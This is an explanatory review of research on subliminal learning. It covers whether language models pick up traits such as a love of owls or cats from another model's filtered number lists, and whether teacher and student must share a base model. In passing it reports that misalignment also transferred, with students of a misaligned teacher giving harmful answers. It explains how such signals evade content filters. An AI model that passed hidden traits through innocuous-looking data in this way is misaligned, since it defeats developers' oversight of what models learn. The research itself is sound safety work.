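# Subliminal learning and the shared-base-model condition: do hidden traits pass between AI models only when both start from the same weights?

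## What was found, and under what condition?

Subliminal learning occurs when a language model picks up a trait from another model by training on that model's outputs, although the outputs have no meaningful connection to the trait. In the best-known demonstration, a model instructed to love owls writes lists of numbers. A second model trains only on those lists, and afterwards it names the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before. Alex Cloud and colleagues from Anthropic, UC Berkeley and the research organisation Truthful AI described the effect in 2025, and Nature published their paper in April 2026.

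Cloud and colleagues also reported that training one model on numbers generated by another changed the first model when both had started from the same trained weights, but did not reliably do so when they had started from different ones. This condition matters because it supposedly rules out hidden traits passing between models that started from different weights.

### The vocabulary

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word, a fragment of a word or a number. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of values that training adjusts. The developer first sets the weights to random values, called the network's initialization. Pretraining then adjusts them on an enormous body of text to produce a base model. To turn a base model into a chat assistant, the developer fine-tunes it, which means training it further on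 a much smaller set of examples. Two models share a base when both were fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheaper method that leaves the pretrained weights alone and trains a small matrix to add to each large one. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, write the update as

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

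where $W_0$ is the original weight matrix, $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices that training fills in, $r$ is the rank (how thin they are) and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor that the developer picks. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which has about 16.8 million entries, a rank-8 adapter has only 65,536 values to learn. Cloud and colleagues used rank 8 in their experiments on open models.

Distillation is training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers do this mainly to get a cheaper version of a large model. According to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Nature Asia's press release for the Nature paper, it was unclear which of the teacher's properties the student also acquires. The number experiment is evidence that a student can learn properties the training text doesn't display, so a developer who reads and cleans the text may not control everything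 that passes to the student.

### The number experiment

The experiment starts from a single model, which Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) call the reference model in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The experimenter makes a teacher by giving this model a system prompt, an instruction that precedes the user's messages. Nief and colleagues used a cat prompt that opens with "You love cats. You think about cats all the time" and ends by telling the model to imbue its answers with that love. Fine-tuning the preference into the teacher also works, but most later studies use a system prompt.

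The teacher then continues lists of numbers. A typical prompt in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) begins "Take these numbers: 192, 437, 362, 144, 711" and asks for up to ten more values of at most three digits each, separated by commas, with no other text. The owl-loving teacher's completion starts 654, 823, 571, 298, 436 and continues with similar numbers. The starting numbers change from prompt to prompt, and Nief and colleagues put the number of possible prompts at about 640,000.

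The experimenter then discards any completion that contains anything except numbers in the requested format, including any in which the teacher mentions kittens. According to Graphcore Research's *Subliminal Learning*, an independent summary of the original paper, each remaining completion contained between one and ten integers from 0 to 999. The replications by Nief and colleagues used 10,000 of these completions per dataset.

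The student is a fresh copy of the reference model. It trains on the prompts and the surviving completions, without the system prompt. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, put this in symbols, and the symbols help. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights of the reference model, $x$ a number prompt and $s^*$ the cat prompt. The teacher's completion $y$ is a sample from

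$$p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x, s^*)$$

The student also begins at $\theta_0$, and training moves its weights $\theta$ so as to reduce the average of

$$-\log p_{\theta}(y \mid x, s)$$

where $s$ is now the model's ordinary default prompt. So the student learns to write, without the cat prompt, the numbers that the teacher wrote with it. Since $s^*$ never reaches the student, any influence it has must travel through which numbers the teacher happened to choose. (This is hard-label distillation: the student trains on text sampled from the teacher and never sees the probabilities the teacher gave to the numbers it didn't write.)

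Finally, the experimenter asks the student about animals. Nief and colleagues used 50 different prompts, drew 100 answers to each, and counted the answers that contained the target word. This measure is crude. They noticed that students of a wolf-loving teacher often named the wolverine, which a search for "wolf" misses, and it isn't obvious how to score that answer. Feng and colleagues found that direct questions can also miss much of the transfer. Many students answered a one-word question about their favourite animal with "Qwen", the name of the model itself, but brought the teacher's animal into stories and other everyday answers.

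### The control student

A rise in cat answers proves little without a comparison, because models have preferences before anyone modifies them. Nief and colleagues found that the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model from Alibaba, mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Training on thousands of lists of numbers might also change a model's answers in ways unrelated to the teacher's preference.

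Cloud and colleagues guarded against both possibilities. They measured the reference model's preferences before any fine-tuning. They also trained a control student in the same way, except that its numbers came from a teacher with no system prompt, and so no induced preference for any animal. If number lists alone pushed models towards owls, the control student would shift too.

Nature Asia reports that the student mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control student. The difference attributable to the teacher's prompt is therefore at least 48 percentage points. Graphcore Research adds that the student's preference shifted towards the teacher's for every animal and tree in the main chart, where each average comes from three random seeds. The control has since become standard. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang,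 Anand and Paulo, 2026) defines transfer as the student's probability of naming the target animal minus that of a matched control.

None of this rules out a leak in the filter. In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suggested that some meaningful reference to the trait had stayed in the data. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at identifying which of them went with the trait. This is decent evidence against a simple code, such as one number standing for owls, but weaker evidence against a subtle one, since a model can respond in training to a pattern that it can't identify when asked. Swapping the student for a different model gives a better answer to Hickok, because a reference with ordinary meaning should work on any model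 trained on ordinary text.

### How widely the preference result held

Nief and colleagues report that, in the original experiments, preferences passed reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which Cloud and colleagues trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The effect was inconsistent in Qwen2.5-7B. Among animals, it appeared only for cat, penguin, panda and phoenix, and not for owl, the best-known example.

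Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's models are more susceptible or whether the difference comes from the training recipe, because OpenAI does not disclose how its service fine-tunes a model. Either way, the Qwen result shows that a shared starting point does not guarantee transfer, so it is at most a necessary condition.

Cloud and colleagues also saw the effect with other kinds of data, including computer code and written-out reasoning, and with a more worrying trait, misalignment. Students trained on numbers generated by a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers.

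### The condition

Cloud and colleagues trained students on data from teachers built on a different model, to test whether the numbers could pass a trait to any model. Brodsky describes one case in *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, an IBM article that draws on an email interview with Cloud. Data from GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest of the GPT-4.1 models, passed a trait to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to a student built on Qwen2.5.

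The Qwen2.5 result is the reply to Hickok. Qwen2.5 was trained on plenty of human text, so if the lists had carried an association that human readers share, such as the link between 666 and evil, it should have picked that up too. Its failure to do so suggests that the signal consists of quirks in how one particular network links numbers to everything else.

Data from one base model did not reliably transfer traits to students built on another. Descriptions of this finding vary in strength. Cloud told Brodsky that the effect "only occurs" when teacher and student derive from the same base model. Nature Asia wrote that it "mainly occurs" in that case, and Hu and colleagues call it "most consistently observed" there. Blank and colleagues use both strengths in a single paper, writing that the effect succeeds "primarily" with a shared start and also that it requires the same model. The weaker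 wording is safer because the null results show only that transfer was too weak to detect in a handful of model pairs under one training recipe. Feng and colleagues, surveying the work up to November 2026, see decent evidence that some transfer does occur between different base models, though more weakly.

The original study found some transfer between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, an apparent exception to the condition. Cloud and colleagues explained this by saying that both models had started from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a network's weights at some stage of its training), which would make the result consistent with the condition.

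The limited public evidence is consistent with this explanation. In Latent Space's *GPT 4.1* (2025), a podcast interview recorded at the models' launch, OpenAI's Michelle Pokrass said that GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini each came from a new pretraining run, whereas the larger GPT-4.1 was "a new mid train". Mid-training usually means large-scale training that continues from an existing model's weights, so GPT-4.1 may have inherited its weights from an earlier network, although Pokrass did not name GPT-4o as the source. If the explanation is correct, the exception is fairly good evidence for the condition, because the transfer occurred between two models that have separate names and release dates but are related. But anyone who infers common descent from the transfer itself cannot also use the pair to test whether common descent matters.

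### Three conditions that people run together

"The same initialization", "the same base model" and "the same model family" are different conditions that cover different pairs of real models, but accounts of the finding use them interchangeably.

A model family is the set of models that one developer releases under one name, and its members need not share a base model. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano are one family, but according to Pokrass the mini and nano versions had their own pretraining runs. The shared-base condition therefore gives no reason to expect transfer from a GPT-4.1 teacher to a GPT-4.1 nano student. Brodsky writes of patterns tied to a specific model family, which is looser than the condition, and also of teacher and student having the same underlying architecture, which is looser still. An architecture specifies only how a network is structured, so two developers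 could use the same one and end up with entirely different weights.

The word "initialization" is more confusing because researchers use it in two ways. Strictly, it means the random weights before pretraining, but people also use it for the weights at the start of a fine-tuning run. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes subliminal learning as transfer through data from models "with the same initialization". The natural reading is that the models began fine-tuning from the same trained weights, meaning they share a base model.

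Models that share a base in the strict sense also share an initialization, because the base model was trained from one set of random weights. But two networks can start from identical random weights, read their pretraining text in a different order and finish as different networks. Tang and colleagues use small research models from a collection called PolyPythia, some of which share initial weights but differ in data order, while others differ in both. *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026), which uses random numbers and no teacher, reports that the numbers that best shifted a model's favourite animal varied with the random seed and data order, even when the training recipe was the same.

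| Pair of models | Same initialization (random weights)? | Same base model? | Same family? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, each with its own fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Yes, if they share a checkpoint | Roughly, if they share a checkpoint | No |
| Two PolyPythia models with the same random weights and different data order | Yes | No | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 nano | No | No | Yes |
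| GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5 | No | No | No |

The test with GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5 belongs in the bottom row of the table, since the two models have different developers, pretraining text and initial random weights. If a trait fails to pass between them, the reason could be that transfer needs a common base, a common initialization or merely similar pretraining data. To separate these explanations, a researcher needs pairs from the middle of the table, but the public seldom knows enough about the ancestry of commercial models to find any.

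The successful tests have the opposite weakness, because teacher and student were more alike than "same base model" requires. In the Qwen experiments, both started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already fine-tuned into a chat assistant, so they shared all of Alibaba's later training as well as the pretraining. Two products that a company builds from one base model by different fine-tuning have less in common. Brodsky reports that traits did not always transfer even between closely related models from different checkpoints, so the condition may be stricter than "same base model" suggests, although the evidence from unrelated models suggests it is looser.

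Cloud found the condition reassuring, telling Brodsky that it leaves "only a limited number of settings" for developers to worry about. Most pairs of models are unrelated. But the condition seems more like a warning for companies that train new models on the outputs of their own earlier ones, as developers often do. Engels and Nanda, who work at Google DeepMind, have already traced some odd behaviours of a Gemini model largely to the teacher whose outputs it trained on.

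## Why would a shared starting point matter?

In Scientific American's account of Cloud's explanation, a neural network resembles a set of pushpins, one for each word, number or concept, joined by strings of different strengths. If training pulls one string in the student towards its position in the teacher, the rest of the student's pins also shift towards the teacher's. This only works if the two sets of pins started in the same arrangement. Otherwise, training the student to match the teacher on numbers could move its pin for "owl" anywhere. A short calculation makes this argument precise and shows that it guarantees little.

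### The gradient argument

Take a network with one numerical output $f(x;\theta)$ for an input $x$ and weights $\theta$. Teacher and student both start at $\theta_0$. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of the output at $\theta_0$, a list with one entry per weight that gives how fast the output on $x$ changes as that weight changes. For a small change $d$ in the weights,

$$f(x;\theta_0+d) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + g(x)\cdot d$$

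where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

The teacher takes one small step to learn the trait. If $L$ is a loss that falls as a model acquires the trait, the step is

$$\Delta_T = -\varepsilon\,\nabla L(\theta_0)$$

The student never sees $L$. It gets an unrelated input $u$ and trains to match the teacher's output on it, by reducing half the squared difference between the two outputs. Before the student moves, the teacher's output on $u$ exceeds its own by about $g(u)\cdot\Delta_T$. One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ therefore changes the student's weights by

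$$\Delta_S = \eta\,\big(g(u)\cdot\Delta_T\big)\,g(u)$$

The dot product of the two steps is positive if the student moved in the teacher's direction and negative if it moved away:

$$\Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T = \eta\,\big(g(u)\cdot\Delta_T\big)^2 \ge 0$$

A square is never negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's. This step changes the student's trait loss by about $\nabla L(\theta_0)\cdot\Delta_S = -\Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T/\varepsilon$. To first order, copying the teacher cannot raise the student's loss on the trait, even when the input has nothing to do with the trait.

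Training on many unrelated inputs adds up many such squares. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, work through the squared-error case for a network with several outputs, a simpler version of a theorem that Cloud and colleagues proved. They add that the dot product is exactly zero only in a special case that random inputs almost never produce.

### The same argument in numbers

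In a model small enough to work through by hand, the output is the sum of two input features, each multiplied by its weight. The trait input $t$ has features (1, 0) and the unrelated input $u$ has features (1, 1). The student starts with weights (0, 0), and the teacher has weights (1, 0) after learning to output 1 on $t$.

The teacher's output on $u$ is 1 and the student's is 0. One gradient step of size 0.5 on half the squared error moves the student's weights to (0.5, 0.5). The student's output on $t$ rises from 0 to 0.5, halfway to the teacher's, although the student never trained on $t$.

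If the student instead has different features for $u$, say (−1, 1), and everything else is unchanged, the same step takes its weights to (−0.5, 0.5), and its output on $t$ falls to −0.5.

| Student | Its features for $u$ | Weights after one step | Output on $u$ | Output on $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same features as the teacher | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Different features | (−1, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) | 1 | −0.5 |

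Both students now match the teacher perfectly on $u$, so their training loss is the same, but one has moved towards the trait and the other away from it.

In a real network the gradient $g(x)$ plays the part of the features, and it depends on the starting weights. Two copies of one network have identical gradients for every input, while networks that started from different weights generally don't. If the teacher's step raised its own output on $t$ with strength $c$, the student's output on $t$ changes by

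$$\eta\,c\,\big[g_S(t)\cdot g_S(u)\big]\big[g_T(u)\cdot g_T(t)\big]$$

where the subscripts mark the student's and the teacher's gradients. The brackets measure how closely each model links the trait input to the unrelated one. With a shared start they are the same number, and the product is a square. With different starts they are two numbers, and the product can have either sign. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive a matrix version of this formula.

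The formula gives the direction of the student's change but not its size. If $u$ had features (0, 1) in both models, the teacher's step would leave its output on $u$ unchanged and the student would have nothing to copy. Li and colleagues think this is why the choice of unrelated input matters so much. They had a cat-loving Qwen2.5-7B teacher respond to three kinds of prompt and trained a student on each set of responses. The student named the cat in 90.8% of answers after training on random numbers, 63.1% after random gibberish and 34.3% after answers to medical questions, compared with 3.2% for an unbiased baseline. They suggest that random inputs activate more of the network and so overlap more with the parts the trait uses. The difference could also arise because a medical answer has to be about medicine, which leaves the teacher less room to express its preference than a list of arbitrary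 numbers does.

The argument also shows that a shared start is sufficient, but not that it is necessary, for the student not to move away from the teacher. Unrelated gradients give products of random sign that tend to cancel, but two networks with different starting weights and similar training might have somewhat similar gradients, whose products would tend to be positive. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) likewise states that the networks must start out very similar unless training on similar data gives them the relevant structures anyway.

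### Many steps, sampled text and a prompted teacher

Real training differs from this derivation in several ways, and one of them is serious.

The smallest problem is that real students take thousands of steps. After the first, the student is no longer at $\theta_0$, and the square is no longer guaranteed. Researchers have mostly tested what happens over many steps on a toy model from Cloud and colleagues, a small network that reads images of handwritten digits. It has ten outputs, one for each digit, and three auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same weights, sees only images of random noise, and trains only to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs. It still learns to classify digits far better than chance.

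Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, trained 100 such students, which averaged 55.3% accuracy where guessing gives 10%. At each step they compared the direction in which the student was moving with the direction that would most improve its digit reading. The cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.0075. For two random directions among this network's roughly 270,000 weights, the cosine would typically be about 0.002 above or below 0. The measured cosine was positive on about 78% of steps, and the small movements toward better digit reading accumulated.

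They then deleted the part of each update that pointed towards better digit reading, whenever there was one. The student's accuracy dropped to 10.1%, but it still matched the teacher's auxiliary outputs as well as before. This is good evidence that the alignment causes the transfer in this toy setting, at least when the student starts from the teacher's starting weights. Li and colleagues extend the derivation to many steps by splitting the student's movement into a term that is never negative and two error terms. They assume that the error terms average out, which is plausible but unproven.

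Sampled text is a different complication. A student of a language model usually sees the numbers that the teacher happened to write, where the derivation has it matching the teacher's exact output. The square survives this on average. Let $p_0(y)$ be the probability that the shared starting model gives to a completion $y$. Averaged over completions sampled from a teacher whose weights have moved by a small $\Delta_T$, the student's first step satisfies

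$$\Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T \approx \eta\sum_y p_0(y)\,\big(\nabla\log p_0(y)\cdot\Delta_T\big)^2 \ge 0$$

This is an average of squares, so it can't be negative either. Any finite set of completions adds noise, which is one reason the experiments need thousands of them. The filter also changes the average a little by removing some completions.

The serious problem for the gradient argument is that its original form doesn't cover the best-known version of the experiment. Most of the number experiments create the teacher's trait with a system prompt, so the teacher's weights don't change and $\Delta_T$ is zero. According to the formulas, the student should then learn nothing, but such students often learn the preference very well.

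### A steering vector in place of a weight change

Blank and colleagues close this gap by treating the prompt as a small change to the model. As a language model processes text, each layer reads a long list of numbers, called activations, and adds to it. A steering vector is a direction that shifts the model's behaviour towards a trait when added to those activations. Blank and colleagues propose that the cat prompt acts on the teacher much as a steering vector would, and that training on the numbers the teacher generates installs a similar vector in the student.

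They measure both vectors directly. Let $h$ be a model's activations at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, $x$ a number prompt, $s^*$ the cat prompt and $s$ a neutral system prompt. Averaging over many number prompts,

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \text{average of } \big[h_{\text{reference}}(s^*,x) - h_{\text{reference}}(s,x)\big]$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \text{average of } \big[h_{\text{student}}(s,x) - h_{\text{reference}}(s,x)\big]$$

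The teacher vector is the shift the prompt causes, and the student vector is the shift fine-tuning causes when no cat prompt is present. During training, the student's shift increasingly aligned with the teacher's, while a control student's cosine similarity with the teacher's stayed at about 0.1. Since every vector comes from number prompts, some of the resemblance might have nothing to do with cats. Blank and colleagues subtracted the part common to all traits and found that each student vector still matched its own teacher's vector and was close to perpendicular to the others.

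Resemblance doesn't show that the vector causes the trait to transfer, so the researchers tested whether the teacher vector is sufficient and necessary for transfer in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model. To test sufficiency, they dropped the cat prompt, added the vector to the reference model's activations while it wrote numbers, filtered the numbers as usual and trained a student on them. The student acquired the preference. To test necessity, they kept the cat prompt but removed the vector's direction from the activations while the model wrote. Students trained on those numbers showed almost none of the effect.

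The student vector did a little less well. Adding it to the untrained reference model raised the rate of cat answers considerably. Resetting the trained student's activations along that direction to the reference model's values removed over half of the trait behaviour, but Blank and colleagues acknowledge that a good part remains unexplained. They also chose the layer and strength separately for each test (layer 23 at strength 3 to show that the Qwen teacher vector is sufficient, layer 20 at strength 1 to show that it is necessary), so "a single vector" is a loose description. A direct measurement of how much the vector captures gave a weaker result. Adding it at the assistant marker improved the reference model's predictions of the cat teacher's numbers by only 32% as much as the cat prompt did.

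The account also extends to teachers with altered weights. Blank and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher on 400 question-and-answer pairs expressing the preference for cats. Its students showed a weaker preference, naming cats 19.2% of the time after nine passes through the data. Removing the student vector still eliminated over 80% of that preference.

The gradient argument also suggests why training would install the teacher's vector in the student. Suppose the student could train one extra vector, starting at zero, which the network adds to its activations where the teacher's vector acts. Replacing $\Delta_T$ with $v_{\text{teacher}}$ and taking the gradient with respect to the activations again gives a square, so the student's first step never points away from the teacher's vector. In practice the student trains ordinary weights and has to produce the shift indirectly. Blank and colleagues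 found that gradients on the cat teacher's numbers still carry a small, consistent component along $v_{\text{teacher}}$, though they call their evidence preliminary. Researchers disagree about whether the optimizer or LoRA determines if that component prevails.

Perhaps the strongest evidence for this picture comes from *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026), which replaced the teacher's prompt with a steering vector and varied the layers where it was applied. When the teacher was steered at later layers, the student's activations also shifted most at later layers. A learned preference for a few numbers would not explain this match. Two other findings also fit the picture. Nief and colleagues found that the single strongest direction in the LoRA update recovers most of the effect at ranks below 64. Li and colleagues trained students to match the teacher's hidden activations on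 only two to five randomly chosen coordinates out of 3,584, and the students still named the cat 50% to 63% of the time.

Hu and colleagues describe the student's task slightly differently, as recovering the teacher's system prompt. They predicted that making student training more like learning a new prompt would strengthen the effect. Two such changes did, one of which was to train and test the student with the same extended system prompt. Both produced subliminal learning in Llama-3 models, which show little of it under the standard method. A steering vector approximates a prompt, so the two descriptions seem compatible.

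### Which traits transfer

If the student copies a vector, a trait should pass only when the vector can produce the trait. Blank and colleagues tested this with 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each animal, they steered the reference model with the teacher vector and recorded how often it named the animal. They then ran the number experiment separately and recorded how often the student named it. The correlation between the two rates was 0.752. Steering never produced the raccoon, rabbit, giraffe or frog, and subliminal learning failed for all four. For the peacock, steering worked but the student learned nothing in two passes through the data. After ten passes, the student had caught up with the steered model.

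The steering vector passes to the student even when it doesn't represent a recognizable trait. Blank and colleagues steered teachers with random directions and trained students on the numbers the teachers generated. The students' activations shifted along the same directions, and the students predicted the steered numbers better than the reference model did. Blank and colleagues call the general process steering vector distillation. On this account, subliminal learning is the special case where the copied direction represents a recognizable trait, such as a love of cats or a tendency to talk like a pirate.

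Tang and colleagues found a weakness in the correlational evidence. In Pythia-160M, a small research model, more of the trait transferred when the vector was better at steering a model, but they could no longer detect this link after controlling for the strength of the teacher's preference. The vector may predict transfer only because teachers with stronger preferences have stronger vectors. This is only weak evidence against the account, because a stronger preference could consist of a stronger vector, in which case controlling for the preference also removes the cause. The tests that add and remove the vector don't depend on the correlation.

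### Why another model learns nothing from the numbers

Adding a cat vector to a model makes it talk about cats, which any reader or other model would recognise, and also shifts the probabilities of numbers in ways that depend on that model's weights. The filter removes the talk of cats but leaves the shifted numbers. A student with the same starting weights can reproduce those shifts by acquiring the cat vector, while a student with different weights might reproduce them by acquiring some other vector, which in that student has nothing to do with cats.

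Blank and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model from a different developer. They extracted vectors for ten traits (four animals and six emotions) in each model. Then they measured whether steering a model with its own vector for a trait helped it predict text that either model had written under that trait's prompt. Their score was the relative fall in loss,

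$$\frac{\text{loss without steering} - \text{loss with steering}}{\text{loss without steering}}$$

so a positive score means that the vector helped. Vectors reliably helped a model predict its own numbers. OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. So whatever loving cats does to Qwen's numbers, it does something else to OLMo's.

When the test was repeated on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Think, two variants from one family, each variant's vectors helped predict the other's numbers, although less than its own. The account predicts this for models that have diverged a little from a common base.

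The full training experiment gave the same result. Qwen students trained on an OLMo teacher's numbers named the cat 1.2% of the time, against 2.0% for untrained Qwen. OLMo students trained on a Qwen teacher's numbers named it 1.7% of the time, against 1.5% for untrained OLMo. The dog and tiger preferences didn't pass either. Some students named the animal much less often than the untrained model (5.2% against 10.1% for dogs in Qwen), which suggests that training on any lists of numbers lowers some animal answers. A control student would have been a fairer comparison than the untrained model, and could reveal a small transfer hidden here. Tang and colleagues used matched controls and detected weak transfer between small models with different starting weights.

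*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* takes the same idea further by modeling the teacher as essentially a random network when it writes the data. A random network does not give related inputs similar outputs, so the mapping from a love of cats to a shift in numbers follows no pattern that another network could work out. Only a student with the same random mapping can work back from the numbers to the trait. This would also explain why shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal in the original experiments, though Tang and colleagues found that in some small models the teacher's number frequencies alone carry much of the signal.

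### Which numbers carry the signal

Zur, Loftus and colleagues studied which of the teacher's numbers matter and, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, proposed an explanation called token entanglement. A modern language model has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens or more, but it computes their probabilities from activations with only a few thousand coordinates. It cannot give each token an independent direction, so raising the probability of one token also raises the probability of others with nearby directions. If "owl" and "087" are entangled, a teacher that loves owls writes 087 slightly more often, and a student that learns to write 087 more often becomes more likely to say "owl".

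Researchers found entangled pairs of animals and numbers by telling Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love an animal, asking for its favourite, and looking for the most probable number among the unlikely answers. Then, without any training, they told the model to love the number. With the prompt "You love the number 23", the probability of "cat" as favourite animal rose from 1% to 90%. This prompting worked for 12 of 18 animals, while subliminal learning worked for 7 of 18 in the original paper, and many of the same animals succeeded or failed under both methods. In the original datasets, most animals' entangled numbers were also more common in lists from the teacher that loved that animal than in lists from other teachers.

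This explains why the student must be the same model, since which tokens are entangled differs by chance between networks, but it accounts for only part of the effect. Zur and colleagues reasoned that entangled numbers are usually improbable, so they barred a GPT-4.1 nano teacher from writing any token with a probability below 5%. Subliminal learning of the owl preference fell from 60% to about 28%. Rare tokens are a harder explanation to reconcile with the results of Nief and colleagues, who found that the cat preference passed best when the teacher always wrote its most probable token and so never wrote rare ones.

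Blank and colleagues raise two further objections. They report that Simon Schrodi and colleagues trained students only on tokens that were not entangled with the trait, and the students acquired the trait anyway. They also point out that a student of a cat-loving teacher never names the cat as its *least* favourite animal. If training had only raised the probability of the word "cat", the word should appear in those answers too.

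Schrodi and colleagues instead traced the signal to divergence tokens, the positions in the data where teachers with different preferences would predict different next tokens. According to Brockers and colleagues, divergence tokens make up about 5% of tokens and carry most of the signal. Nief and colleagues report that leaving them out of the student's training loss eliminates the effect.

The gradient argument partly explains this. Where the cat-loving teacher and the unprompted model give the same probabilities, the student's expected gradient is zero, so the signal must come from positions where they differ. It is more surprising that so few positions matter, and this explains how lists that look random can carry a trait. It doesn't explain why imitating the teacher at those positions should make a model love cats. We still need the steering-vector account for that, and the two fit together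 reasonably well. The vector changes the teacher's choice at a small number of positions where the top options were nearly tied, and training on those choices moves the student toward the same vector.

### Which part of the starting point has to match

The steering-vector account fails on the toy digit-reading network. Adding a fixed vector to a layer's activations is the same as changing its bias terms, the constants the layer adds to its result. But when Blank and colleagues let a student network train only its bias terms, its accuracy stayed near 10%. They leave explaining this result to future work. Either subliminal learning covers two separate mechanisms, or both are cases of a more general one, and the gradient argument is the obvious candidate for that.

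In the toy setting, Li and colleagues found that their student read 75.2% of digits correctly when it shared the teacher's starting weights and 9.5% when it didn't, and concluded that shared initialization is a "strict prerequisite". Brockers and colleagues reached a different conclusion by changing one part of the student at a time. They divided the network into hidden layers, which turn the image into an internal representation, and two output layers that read it, a class head for the ten digits and an auxiliary head for the meaningless outputs.

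Giving the student new random hidden layers weakened the transfer but did not eliminate it if there were enough auxiliary outputs. Transfer occurred even when the student had one hidden layer more or fewer than the teacher, or was a convolutional network, which scans an image in patches. But replacing the auxiliary head severely disrupted transfer, and replacing the class head reduced accuracy to chance in every test.

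Their explanation doesn't require the student to start near the teacher. Each auxiliary output is a fixed random view of the teacher's internal representation. A student with the same auxiliary head can match enough of those views only by building a similar representation. If it also has the teacher's class head, that head can already classify digits from the representation. A student with a different class head may have learned just as much but can't use it to classify digits. The student must also be about as expressive as the teacher, since students that were too narrow couldn't match the outputs and students that were too wide memorised the noise.

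Li and colleagues also found evidence for this. Their student, which shared the starting weights and trained only its hidden layers with both heads frozen, reached 73.1%. The shared heads could therefore account for much of the apparent benefit of a shared start. But starting with the same heads doesn't guarantee transfer. Brockers and colleagues also made transfer fail between networks with identical starting weights by making the internal representation very large. In those networks, training moved the heads, mainly the student's auxiliary head, away from their starting values.

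It is unclear how much of this applies to language models, which use one output layer for all tokens. Brockers and colleagues suggest that the number tokens could act as the auxiliary head and the animal tokens as the class head. They predict that one teacher could pass its traits to a whole family of students, because models of different sizes in one family often have similarly arranged output layers.

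Blank and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5 count against that prediction. They trained students on numbers generated by a 7-billion-parameter teacher that preferred cats. Students of four other sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, named the cat at most 0.7 percentage points more often than before training, while the rate for students of the teacher's size rose by 65.7 points. The output layers of the different-sized models may not be similar enough for the toy model's rule to apply, but Brockers and colleagues have not yet tested on language models how similar they would need to be.

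## Is a shared base model strictly necessary?

A shared base model is not strictly necessary, but it makes a large difference. The best evidence comes from small language models with a public training history. Tang and colleagues varied the initialization, the order and content of the pretraining text, the model size and the architecture. A preference for an animal passed through lists of numbers under every condition they tried. But when teacher and student had different base models, most students did no better than the controls, and the rest usually gained only a few percentage points.

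### Models with a public history

Pythia is a family of open models from EleutherAI, which also released the pretraining text and copies of the weights from many points in pretraining. Tang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Pythia-160M, which has less than a fortieth as many weights as Qwen2.5-7B. The PolyPythia models come from repeating the same training run with other random seeds. Some differ only in data order, and others differ in both data order and starting weights. A third set, the weight-seed models, are supposed to differ only in their starting weights, which would make them ideal for testing whether initialization matters.

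Those models can't be used for that test. Their earliest saved copies contain new random weights, but one step later they hold exactly the weights of Pythia-160M, so something in the training run evidently reset them. They therefore share both initialization and data order with Pythia-160M. They seem to differ from it only because the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, kept a running average that included one gradient from the discarded weights. By the end of pretraining, this small difference had grown, and the models were about as far from Pythia-160M as models trained on the same text in a different order. Preferences also passed much less well between the reset models and Pythia-160M than between two copies of Pythia-160M.

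The researchers therefore trained new models with truly different starting weights. They also repeated the original run with its original seeds, on eight processors instead of 32. Dividing the work differently changes how the arithmetic rounds, and these tiny differences can accumulate over 143,000 steps. Transfer between this rerun and Pythia-160M was only about as strong as transfer between models with different data orders. So a shared base model has to mean the same trained weights, because repeating the training run doesn't reproduce them.

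Tang and colleagues used OLMo-1B models as a second family. These models have about a billion weights each and a different architecture from Pythia. They come in versions pretrained on three text collections and from different initializations.

### Students that beat every control

All of these are base models, so they continue text and don't answer questions. To make a teacher, the researchers fine-tuned a model on 50 sentence openings such as "My favorite animal is the", each followed by the chosen animal. They then ran the number experiment as usual, with 10,000 lists for each student. To test the students, they measured the probability each one gave to the animal as the next word, averaged over 50 new openings. This measure is more sensitive than counting sampled answers because it shows a change from 1% to 2% directly.

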